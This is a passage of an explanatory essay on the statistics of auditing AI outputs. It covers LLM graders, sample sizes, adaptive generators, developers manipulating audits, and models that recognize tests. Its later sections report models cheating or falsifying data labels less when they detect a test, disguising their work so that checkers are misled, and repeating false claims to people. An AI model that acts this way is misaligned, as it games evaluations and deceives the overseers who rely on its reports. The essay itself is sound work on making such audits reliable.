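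Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the method on simulated data with small samples. Each human check was worth about 1.5 checks without a grader when ρ² was 0.4, and about 2.3 when it was 0.6. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to justify using a grader. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human checks for each condition being compared, because the correction is unreliable with very few checks.

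### Why a grader alone certifies nothing

An auditor cannot certify any total from an AI grader's scores without some outside knowledge of the grader's errors, even if the grader seems good enough to replace the human checks altogether.

Suppose a developer claims 1,000 breaches and the grader flags exactly 1,000 tickets. In one case, those tickets are the only breaches and the claim is true. In another, 4,000 of the tickets that the grader passed are also breaches, so the true total is 5,000. The scores are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on the scores must accept the claim with the same probability, a, in both. The rule wrongly rejects the true claim with probability 1 − a and wrongly accepts the false one with probability a. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

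The auditor needs evidence from true values about what the graders miss. Grading more tickets or adding more graders does not help, because all the graders could have passed the same 4,000 breaches.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a grader that passes every answer and so reports 100% accuracy however accurate the model is. Less extreme graders also leave the model's true accuracy uncertain. If a grader passes 80% of answers, it may be grading perfectly, and the model is right 80% of the time. But the grader may instead pass 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, which would mean the model is right only half the time.

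An AI grader can agree closely with people on a trial set and still distort a comparison, because its remaining errors may all favor one side. Arawjo built a simulated example in which a developer rewrites a prompt to make an assistant's feedback plainer. The rewrite improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it, and the grader is biased toward long answers. The grader's scores agree closely with human ones (intraclass correlation 0.83), yet across 60 transcripts they show a change of −0.08 points. Correcting the estimate with 15 human-scored transcripts per version gives a gain of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

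### A limit of one half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no such correction can reduce the number of human checks by more than half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades.

A short calculation for pass-or-fail grades shows where the half comes from. The support agent, with 1,000 breaches in 1,000,000 tickets, is right 99.9% of the time. A grader that is no more accurate gives at least 1,000 wrong grades. Those errors do the least harm if the grader catches every breach and wrongly flags 1,000 clean tickets. Even then, a flag is right only half the time. For a model with accuracy a above 50%, this best arrangement of errors gives

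ρ² = 1 − 1/(2a),

which is always below one half. At an accuracy of 80%, ρ² can be at most 0.375, so at least 62.5% of the human checks remain.

The limit applies to many graders, because a grader must be wrong on fewer than one ticket in a thousand to be more accurate than the agent. Even a useless grader that passes every ticket is right on 99.9% of them, exactly as often as the agent. In practice, Dorner and colleagues measured savings even smaller than the limit allows.

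The limit does not apply when the grader is more accurate than the model, which can happen when a strong model grades a weaker one or when mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the share of failures that the grader catches multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. A grader that caught all 1,000 breaches with 200 false flags would have a ρ² of about 0.83 and reduce the number of human checks by about five sixths. The newest and strongest models are the hardest to grade this accurately, because there may be no better model to grade them.

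The calculation also assumes that people check a uniform sample. An auditor who instead uses the grader's scores to choose which records people check can avoid far more than half of the human checks, even if the grader is less accurate than the model.

### Rare failures

Suppose the grader flags 2,000 tickets and catches 900 of the 1,000 breaches. It gives 1,200 wrong grades (1,100 false flags and 100 missed breaches), so it is slightly less accurate than the agent. Its ρ² is about 0.40. For a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence, uniform sampling without a grader takes about 384,000 checks, before the correction for a finite list. Prediction-powered inference with a uniform sample reduces that to about 229,000.

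A better plan is to have people check all 2,000 flagged tickets, which settles 900 breaches exactly. The only uncertainty left is about the 100 breaches among the 998,000 unflagged tickets. Write N for the number of unflagged tickets, M for the number of breaches among them and E for the permitted error in breaches. A uniform sample of the unflagged tickets then needs

n ≈ z²NM/E²

checks. With E = 100, this gives about 38,000, so the whole audit takes about 40,000 checks. That is roughly a tenth of the 384,000, or a seventh of the 277,000 that remain after the finite-population correction.

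A sample of 38,000 unflagged tickets contains about four breaches on average, and each represents 26 breaches on the list. Even so, the estimate falls within 10% of the true total about 96% of the time. Halving the permitted error to 5% means checking about 153,000 unflagged tickets, before the finite-population correction.

Breaches the grader misses account for nearly all of these checks. If it had missed 500 breaches instead of 100, the same formula would give about 192,000 checks of unflagged tickets. Each false flag adds only one check, so an auditor should set the grader to flag too much. If it flagged 10,000 tickets and caught 990 breaches, people would check 8,000 more flagged tickets, but the formula would give only about 3,800 checks of unflagged ones.

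The auditor does not know how many breaches the grader missed. If people checked 3,800 unflagged tickets and found no breach, up to about 780 missed breaches would still be plausible at 95% confidence. Ruling out more than 100 takes about 30,000 checks that find no breach, even if the grader missed none. Tests of AI graders commonly use much smaller samples.

Small samples can also make a grader look perfect. A uniform sample of 1,000 tickets has about a 10% chance of including any of the 100 missed breaches. If the grader and the human checkers agree on every sampled ticket, the usual formulas give an uncertainty of zero. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial records to such samples, one for each kind of error.

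### Letting the scores guide the sample

Flags divide the list into only two groups, but many graders give a score on a scale, and an auditor can base each record's chance of selection on its score. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) developed an early version of this for company accounts. An AI system estimates the misstated fraction of each transaction, and the auditor wants to know the misstated fraction of the whole account to within a chosen margin.

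Ideally, the auditor would draw transactions in proportion to their misstated amounts, because every draw would then give the same estimate. Those amounts are unknown, so Shekhar and colleagues multiply each transaction's reported value by the AI's score and draw in proportion to the product. In their simulations, with scores within 10% of the true misstated fraction, this took fewer checks than sampling in proportion to reported value alone. But the method requires a known limit on the grader's errors, because the auditor would almost never draw a badly misstated transaction with a score near zero.

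Without such a limit, the auditor can draw transactions in proportion to their value and use the scores only to reduce noise. When a sampled transaction scores higher than the average draw, the auditor expects a larger misstatement and adjusts the result downward. These adjustments average out to zero, so they add no bias. Statisticians call this a *control variate*, and prediction-powered inference uses the same idea. The auditor estimates the size of the adjustment from earlier checks. In simulated accounts, the method saved many checks when the scores were highly correlated with the misstatements, and the adjustment shrank toward zero when they were not.

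The auditor can also stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough by using a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each check, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who looks at it after every check and stops when the result seems good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

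Shekhar and colleagues construct the sequence from imaginary bets. For each possible misstated share m, the auditor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m before every check. In the simplest case, with value-proportional draws and replacement, the capital after each check is multiplied by

1 + b(Z − m),

where Z is the misstated fraction of the sampled transaction and b is the size and direction of the bet. If m is the true share, the bets are fair and the capital has no tendency to grow. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the auditor can therefore discard every value of m for which the capital reaches 20.

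To test whether 5% of the value is misstated, the auditor can bet all the capital that the next transaction is correct. Each correct transaction then multiplies the capital by 1/0.95, so after 59 in a row it passes 20 times its starting value. Certification takes the same number of checks, and here too one wholly false transaction ends the test, because it wipes out the capital. If the auditor bets only half the capital each time, the test needs 116 correct transactions, but a wholly false one only halves the capital, and about 27 more correct ones restore it.

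*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI evaluation. Records arrive one at a time, three cheap graders score each, and every record has some chance of a human check. The method uses earlier checks to estimate which records have the least predictable human verdicts, and sends more of those to people.

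In one test, Gao and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They estimated how often another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the user's vote, which was about 62% of the time. Their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

Being able to stop at any time requires many more checks. With a sample size fixed in advance and no grader, the normal approximation gives about 362 checks for an interval of that width. In this test, then, the graders saved fewer checks than the option to stop at any time added. Graders do help when the sample size is fixed. In a simulation with a budget of about 2,000 checks, the method gave an interval 3.4 points wide, which would take about 3,300 checks using humans alone.

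In the simulations, having people check the records on which the graders were unsure worked about as well as uniform sampling, while having them check those on which the graders disagreed worked markedly worse. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer checks than uniform sampling. When Gao and colleagues made all three graders fail together on about 8% of records, the intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time. The intervals are valid because the checks are selected at random, so bad graders only make the intervals wider.

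### Correcting for the grader's error rates

Another way to correct a grader is to measure how often it makes each kind of mistake. If it passes a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and passes a share q of all answers, the model's true accuracy is

θ = (q − f)/(s − f).

The *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, corrects a grader's pass rate for its errors. If a grader passes 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong ones and 66% of all answers, the true accuracy is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 60%.

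One clear advantage of the formula, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the checked records and the records under audit, as long as the grader's error rates on correct and on wrong answers are the same in both sets. An auditor could therefore reuse last month's human checks even if the breach rate had changed. The simple correction by the average difference would be biased in that case, but not if people checked a fresh random sample of the current list.

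But estimating s and f can take more human checks than estimating the accuracy directly. Dividing by s − f also magnifies every error if the grader separates correct and wrong answers poorly. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, the second of which includes images. They calculated how many human labels each of the 56 pairs of grader and graded model would save under ideal conditions. Only six pairs would save any on MMLU-Pro, and none would on MMMU-Pro.

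High agreement with humans was a poor guide to how many human labels a grader saved. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and gave the best result, with about 31% fewer labels. These figures leave out the work of finding enough correct and wrong answers to calibrate the grader. Because running the grader also costs money, the method saved money on the six favorable pairs only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

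Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Chatbot Arena, where none of seven graders beat human checks alone. GPT-4.1-mini did beat them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. If a grader is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, their condition requires an accuracy of at least 85%, and 85% is enough only when the model under test is right half the time.

Much of this poor performance comes from the formula rather than the graders. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a grader passes 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. With unlimited AI-graded answers, the Rogan–Gladen formula needs about 91% more human checks than a direct audit. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight needs about 34% fewer than a direct audit, because it also uses the human checks as direct evidence of the model's accuracy.

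The formula does even worse when breaches are rare. The grader that flagged 2,000 tickets and caught 900 breaches has a false-flag rate of about 0.11%. To estimate that rate precisely enough to keep the error in the breach count within 10%, people would need to check about 520,000 clean tickets, more than a direct audit takes.

An auditor can also use the grader's error rates to test whether the true failure rate is within a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of answers the grader flags, then lowers the second limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the limit on the true failure rate is 25%, and the grader flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. If exactly 25% of answers were failures, the grader would flag 30% of all answers, so the limit on flags is 30% before it is lowered.

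Suppose the grader's error rates are estimated from 100 human checks, 25 of them on failures, and the grader then scores 10,000 answers. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, the model is certified only if the grader flags less than about 25.0% of the answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. If the auditor knew the grader's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of 24.1% would be low enough. With only the 100 human checks, the estimated failure rate would have to be below 17.9%. The 10,000 graded answers add little in this example because the grader's error rates are still uncertain.

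Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce that uncertainty by restricting the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the same human labels. Their method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they estimated the rates separately for different levels of grader confidence. The largest gains came with few human labels. But the estimate is biased if the true error rates lie outside the chosen range, so an auditor who needs a firm failure probability δ loses some protection by choosing the method with the smaller average error.

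### Panels of graders

If one grader is unreliable, an auditor might average the scores of many. This works well only if the graders make different mistakes. For k graders whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation r, the average is as precise as that of

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent graders. With r = 0.48, a panel of 32 counts as two, and no panel, however large, counts as more than 2.1.

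Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found about that much overlap in practice. They gave 32 models three language-inference tasks in which many people had already labeled each item. The panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes when measured by whether each model was right or wrong, and 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people when measured by how well its votes matched the spread of human opinion. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise the second figure to 4.0 at most.

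Correlated errors limit how far a panel of graders can raise ρ² in an audit. Suppose each grader's score is the true value plus an error that is unrelated to the true values and varies as much as they do. With one grader, the audit then still needs 50% of the human checks. With a panel of 32, it would need 3% if the graders' errors were independent, but it needs 33% if the errors are correlated at r = 0.48.

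Choosing graders that make different mistakes helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The best replacements were weaker models, ranked between 15th and 32nd, that made different mistakes. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and a measure of the variety of their errors rose by 25% to 56%.

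## The view that a strategic generator can defeat a sample of any size

Every number of checks given so far assumes that the checked records resemble the unchecked ones. A strategic generator may break that assumption, but it can't do so just by adapting to the audit. Random sampling works even if the generator can adapt to every previous draw, as long as the auditor decides whether to check each record only after the generator has finished it.

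### A generator that watches every draw

If the list is complete before the auditors draw the sample, the sampling formulas hold no matter how the records depend on each other, even if the support agent wrote all 1,000,000 tickets with the audit in mind.

An audit that runs during the month gives the generator more information. Suppose the auditor tosses a biased coin each time the agent closes a ticket, and people check the ticket if the coin lands heads, which happens with probability q. The agent sees the result before it starts the next ticket. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) explains that the standard Chernoff bound does not cover this case, because the records now depend on earlier tosses.

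Let xᵢ be 1 if ticket i contains a breach and 0 if it does not, and let Cᵢ be 1 if the coin selects it. The estimate counts each checked breach 1/q times, so its error after i tickets is

Dᵢ = Σ xⱼ(Cⱼ/q − 1), summed over all j ≤ i.

A clean ticket leaves the error unchanged. With q = 3%, a breach raises it by 32.3 with probability 3% and lowers it by 1 with probability 97%, so the average change is zero. The agent can use every earlier toss to decide whether to break policy, but it cannot change the odds of the next one. The error is therefore a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game, in which the next step always averages zero whatever has happened before.

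The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add even though the tickets depend on each other. Each breach contributes (1 − q)/q, or roughly 1/q, to the variance. For W breaches, the typical error is therefore about √(W/q), or 1/√(qW) as a fraction of W. The expected number of breaches in the sample is k = qW, so the relative error is about 1/√k, as it is for a fixed list.

Freedman's inequality, from 1975, turns this into a guarantee. The chance that the relative error exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−ε²k/(2 + 2ε/3)), so the auditor needs

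k ≥ (2 + 2ε/3) · ln(2/δ)/ε².

With ε and δ both at 5%, the sample must contain about 3,000 breaches, roughly twice the 1,537 that the normal approximation gives for a fixed list. If a tenth of all tickets contain breaches, finding that many takes about 30,000 checks. For the support agent's 1,000 breaches, keeping the factor 1 − q in the calculation gives 756,000 checks, compared with 606,000 for a fixed list.

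The agent can also use what it sees to decide when to stop breaking policy. This doesn't help it once the number of breaches has passed the level the auditor planned for, because the same bound covers every later stopping point at once. Below that level, it can ruin the estimate. With q = 0.1%, an agent that stopped as soon as people checked one of its breaches would always leave exactly one in the sample. The estimate would then always be 1,000, while the true number would be between about 50 and 3,000 nine times out of ten.

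### Many metrics at once

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, studied this contest as a game in which the generator sees the whole current sample before it writes each record. They also cover *reservoir sampling*, which keeps a fixed number k of records from a list of unknown length. The first k records fill the reservoir, and after that record i replaces a randomly chosen one with probability k/i. Here, too, the error is a martingale. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) gives this error as i times the share of breaches in the reservoir, minus the number of breaches among the first i records.

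Their guarantee concerns additive error. To track M yes-or-no metrics, all to within a and all at once, a reservoir of

k ≥ 2(ln M + ln(2/δ))/a²

records is enough. For a = 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, one metric takes 2,952 records, four times what Hoeffding's inequality requires for a fixed list. A thousand metrics take 8,478, less than three times as many as one. An auditor who needs every running figure during the month to be accurate, and not just the final one, has to add only terms of the order of ln(1/a) and ln ln n for a list of n tickets.

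For a fixed list, the sample size depends on the VC dimension of the metrics, which can be far smaller than their number. For example, the shares of tickets below each possible handling time together determine the median, and they have a VC dimension of 1 however finely the clock measures. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a sample of this size no longer suffices against an adaptive generator. If the generator makes each new value larger than every value already in the sample and smaller than every earlier value outside it, the sample ends up containing exactly the smallest values on the list, and its median is useless as an estimate of the list's median.

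The attack needs numbers with about as many binary digits as there are tickets, so it doesn't threaten a log that records whole minutes. With 1,000 possible handling times, there are 1,000 shares to track, and 8,478 records again keep all of them within 5 points. The attack also can't distort the total number of minutes, because the total adds one value per ticket and the martingale argument applies to it directly. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) shows that a sample can track an infinite family of metrics against such a generator if and only if the family has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner who must label examples one at a time.

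### Fixing the records before the draw

All these guarantees fail if the generator can predict the result of a toss before it writes the ticket. Suppose it can predict a share u of the checks and follows policy on those tickets. The measured breach rate is (1 − u)p instead of p, so the estimate is too low by the fraction u at every sample size. If the auditor announces that people will check every hundredth ticket, u can be 1, and people may find no breaches in 10,000 checks.

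Changing records after the draw has the same effect. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, reported by Reuters in 2025, in which Japanese regulators searched Meta's public Ad Library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look much cleaner than it was.

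Changing a few answers can be enough to mislead an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often a model approves people from two groups of 200. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so changing two of the 400 answers hides a one-point difference.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the complete list before the draw by publishing its *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single digit. The auditor generates the random ticket numbers, or derives them from a public seed, only after the hash is published. The developer must commit to the transcripts as well as the entries, because people need the transcripts to find out what really happened.

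A hash shows that nobody has changed the list since it was published, but not that it was correct then. False entries made before the commitment do not invalidate the method, since the sample catches them at the usual rate. False transcripts are more serious because they can make a false entry look correct. The hash also does not reveal tickets that the developer left out.

### Tickets that never reach the list

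If 300 of the 1,000 breaches are on tickets missing from the list, people who check every listed ticket will count 700. The relative error is 30%, and no sample from the list can reduce it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines audits that are vulnerable to this problem because the auditor calculates a system's fairness from a subset of data supplied by the audited company. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which platforms delayed promised data, withheld it, or supplied data with errors that undermined published research.

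The accountants dealt with this by sampling from a source where missing items would appear. For AI records, software can often check every item instead of a sample. If the customers' email provider or a payment company keeps its own log, software can match every conversation in that log against the developer's list without any human checks.

Suppose the outside log shows 1,010,000 conversations, and the list has 1,000,000, with 1,000 known breaches. Only about 1% of the conversations are missing, but those 10,000 are ten times the number of known breaches. If the developer can recover the missing transcripts, the auditor adds them to the list and samples as before. If not, the true number of breaches could be anything from 1,000 to 11,000. To keep this uncertainty within 5% of the known breaches, no more than 50 conversations can be missing.

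The method depends on a log that the developer doesn't control. Conversations in a company's own app may not be recorded anywhere else, and an outside log of conversations may not show what the agent did during them.

### When the developer can change the model

An auditor who wants to know how the agent behaves in general has to worry about changes to the model as well as to the list. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced *manipulation-proofness*, a guarantee against changes the owner makes to the model after an audit. An audit is manipulation-proof if any replacement model that gives the same answers to the audited questions would also score nearly the same on the property being audited.

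This is achievable for simple models. If a model can only approve loans above an income cut-off, about 20 well-chosen questions locate the cut-off among a million possible incomes, which determines the answers to all other questions. Richer models leave the owner more freedom. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) derives conditions under which no efficient manipulation-proof audit exists, and tests common models for tabular data. It concludes that the owner of a large-capacity model can always game an audit without losing much accuracy, so regulators need more than the ability to ask questions. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies the same problem for an auditor who can see at most a fixed number of answers.

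Godinot and colleagues try to make such manipulation harder by hiding which answers the auditor checks. The developer has to answer far more questions than the auditor will use. The auditor then retrieves the answers it wants through *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that keeps the developer from learning which ones were retrieved. The developer therefore has to falsify many more answers to hide the same unfairness.

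A developer that falsifies more answers is more likely to be caught. The auditor can include test questions for which it already knows the model's ordinary answers, for example from using the public service as a customer. This works only if the developer cannot recognize the test questions by their wording or source. The chance of missing every change is then (1 − ε)ᵏ, where ε is the share of answers altered and k is the number of test questions. With 20 test questions and 400 answers in total, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching at least one change if the developer alters two answers, and an 88% chance if it alters 40.

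A developer can affect the result without altering the audited model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes *hard manipulation*, in which a developer edits a model's parameters, from *soft manipulation*, in which it trains many models and presents the one that suits it. An auditor with the training data and code can detect hard manipulation, but soft manipulation can go undetected even after a full retraining, because the code and data did produce the chosen model. Soft manipulation is easier to detect if the developer registers in advance how it will choose a model, but only if the auditor can also inspect the code and data.

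An audit can also test the wrong model by accident. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some prompts that evaluators sent to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's apps triggered a safeguard, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the coding app, only a separate log entry showed the switch. If 5% of answers come from a model that fails three times as often, the measured failure rate is 10% too high, regardless of sample size. Complete logs solve this particular problem once evaluators know to look for it.

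### Models that recognize a test

Even if the developer never changes the model, it may behave differently when it detects a test. Let p be its failure rate in real use, and suppose it detects a share s of tests and passes all of those. The measured rate is then (1 − s)p, so the relative error is s regardless of the number of tests.

In the table, the true failure rate is 1%, and the model recognizes 20% of tests and passes all of those, so the measured rate averages 0.8%. More tests narrow the interval around 0.8% instead of the true 1%.

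| Tests | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25% to 1.35% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.63% to 0.97% | No |
| 100,000 | 0.74% to 0.86% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.78% to 0.82% | No |

If a model also misclassifies a share f of real conversations as tests and behaves well in those too, the relative error falls to (s − f)/(1 − f). The error therefore depends on how much more often the model classifies a conversation as a test during tests than during real use.

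Current models can often tell evaluations from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test a higher "test" score than a random real conversation, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. These results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

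OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models recognize a test without being prompted. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra write that turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. If Astra had behaved well in every case where it mentioned a test, and if 0.76% were its rate in real use, the measured failure rate would be about 9% too low.

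An AI monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) for serious misbehavior, and 73 of Sol's. With only 34 flags, chance alone leaves Astra's rate anywhere from about 0.043% to 0.088%, so the sampling error here is larger than the error from stated recognition. Recognition is also unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If the two models misbehaved equally often, Astra would have had to recognize and pass more than half of the tasks to halve the number of flags. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

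Recognition is far more common in more artificial tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra in six environments before its release. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. In one task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Recognizing half of the tests could hide half of the failures, but to make a failure rate of 36% look like 0.17%, Astra would have had to recognize more than 99% of them. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Models can recognize a test without mentioning it, so the rate at which they mention it is only a lower limit on s.

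### How much recognition changes behavior

The share of recognized tests equals the relative error only if recognition turns every failure into a pass, and the evidence for such a large effect is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the research. In a 2025 experiment, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. In a 2026 experiment, such changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. In a third study, the size and direction of the effects differed between models.

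Anthropic's reports differ from model to model. In October 2025, it withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, such as tests for blackmail, because the model had often said it was being tested. The company did not trust the results to represent real behavior, according to the model's system card, as quoted by Willison (2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

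Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as well as its words. A judge found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rates.

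A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2, in a single coding environment, that it was taking part in a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If 34% were the rate in real use, a test that Fable 5.2 always recognized would understate cheating by about 79%. However, peralice calls the results very tentative.

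Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet say how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only because it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the 12% rate would overstate how often it would attack in real use.

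The best reply is to audit real use. The support agent's tickets come from real customers, so the tickets people check look no more like a test to the agent than the others do. This works only for a model already in service. For a new model, OpenAI's replay of old tasks comes closer to real use than an invented scenario does. When another model had to pick the real trajectory from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

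Ordinary work contains few of the extreme situations that worry evaluators most. The replay of 54,218 tasks produced no cases in OpenAI's most severe category. The rate is therefore below about 0.0055% at 95% confidence, provided the monitor missed no cases and the model didn't behave better because it recognized the replay as a test. This result is little evidence about how the model would act in situations that never came up in the old tasks.

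Evaluators can also try to measure the effect of recognition and correct for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activations, they got it to behave during the test as it did with real users. An outside auditor rarely has the access this requires. Without a good estimate of s, the auditor can only give a range. If s may be anything from 0 to 50%, a measured rate of 0.8% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

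### Records that mislead the checker

Human checkers miss some breaches and see others that aren't there. If they miss a share m of breaches and wrongly mark a share f of clean tickets, the measured rate is on average

(1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

Suppose people miss 10% of breaches and wrongly mark one clean ticket in a thousand as a breach. If they checked the support agent's whole list, they would find 900 of the 1,000 breaches and add 999 false ones, for a total of 1,899. They would be right on 99.9% of tickets and still overstate the total by 90%. When failures are rare, false alarms cause most of the error in the total, and checking more tickets doesn't reduce that error.

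The rates m and f may also depend on the generator, since a model can describe its work in a way that hides what it did. When peralice first skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's account made the flags look like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. Apollo observed something similar in the data-labeling task, where Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human, or failed to correct them, during follow-up questions. Neither case measures how often models mislead checkers, but both show that a hurried reading of a model's own account is a poor human check.

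Blind double checking, in which a second person examines the ticket without seeing the first person's verdict, removes many honest mistakes. Removing false alarms takes few extra checks, because only the marked tickets need a second look. In a sample of 100,000 tickets, the first checker would mark about 190, of which 100 are clean. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second checker would clear almost all of the 100 in 190 more checks. About nine of the 90 real breaches would also drop out, unless a third person settled the disagreements.

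Finding missed breaches takes more work because a second person has to recheck the tickets that the first person passed. The overlap between their findings then gives an estimate of how many breaches both missed. If each finds 90 breaches and 81 of them are the same, each has found 90% of what the other found, and the best estimate of the total is 90 × 90/81 = 100.

This calculation underestimates the number of breaches when some records mislead both checkers in the same way. Suppose that 10 of 100 breaches come with explanations so convincing that neither checker notices them, and that each checker independently misses a tenth of the other 90. Each then finds 81, about 73 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of 90, which corrects for the checkers' independent mistakes but leaves out all ten disguised breaches.

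The auditor could plant tickets with known breaches to measure what share of them human checkers miss. About 140 planted tickets would be enough to measure a miss rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points. The result would apply only to breaches as easy to spot as the planted ones. For disguised breaches, the second checker needs different evidence from the first, such as the refund the customer actually received instead of the agent's account of it.

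## Repeated audits and models trained on audit results

A random sample can also mislead when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. The sampling formulas assume that the auditor chose the question before drawing the sample. If a developer uses the results to choose which model to release, or an auditor uses them to decide what to ask next, the same sample no longer gives an unbiased answer about that model or that new question.

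### Choosing the best of many versions

Human checks take a lot of work, so developers have reason to reuse them. Suppose people have worked out the correct resolution of 400 past tickets, and software can score any new version of the support agent against them. The developer tries 16 versions, each of which would resolve 80% of all tickets. A version's score on 400 tickets has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points, so some versions will look better than others by luck.

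*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the average maximum of 16 independent normal draws as 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring version will therefore score about 83.5%, although it would resolve only 80% of new tickets. Statisticians call this inflation the *winner's curse*, and the table gives its average size in percentage points.

| Versions tried | 400 tickets | 1,600 tickets | 6,400 tickets |
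|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

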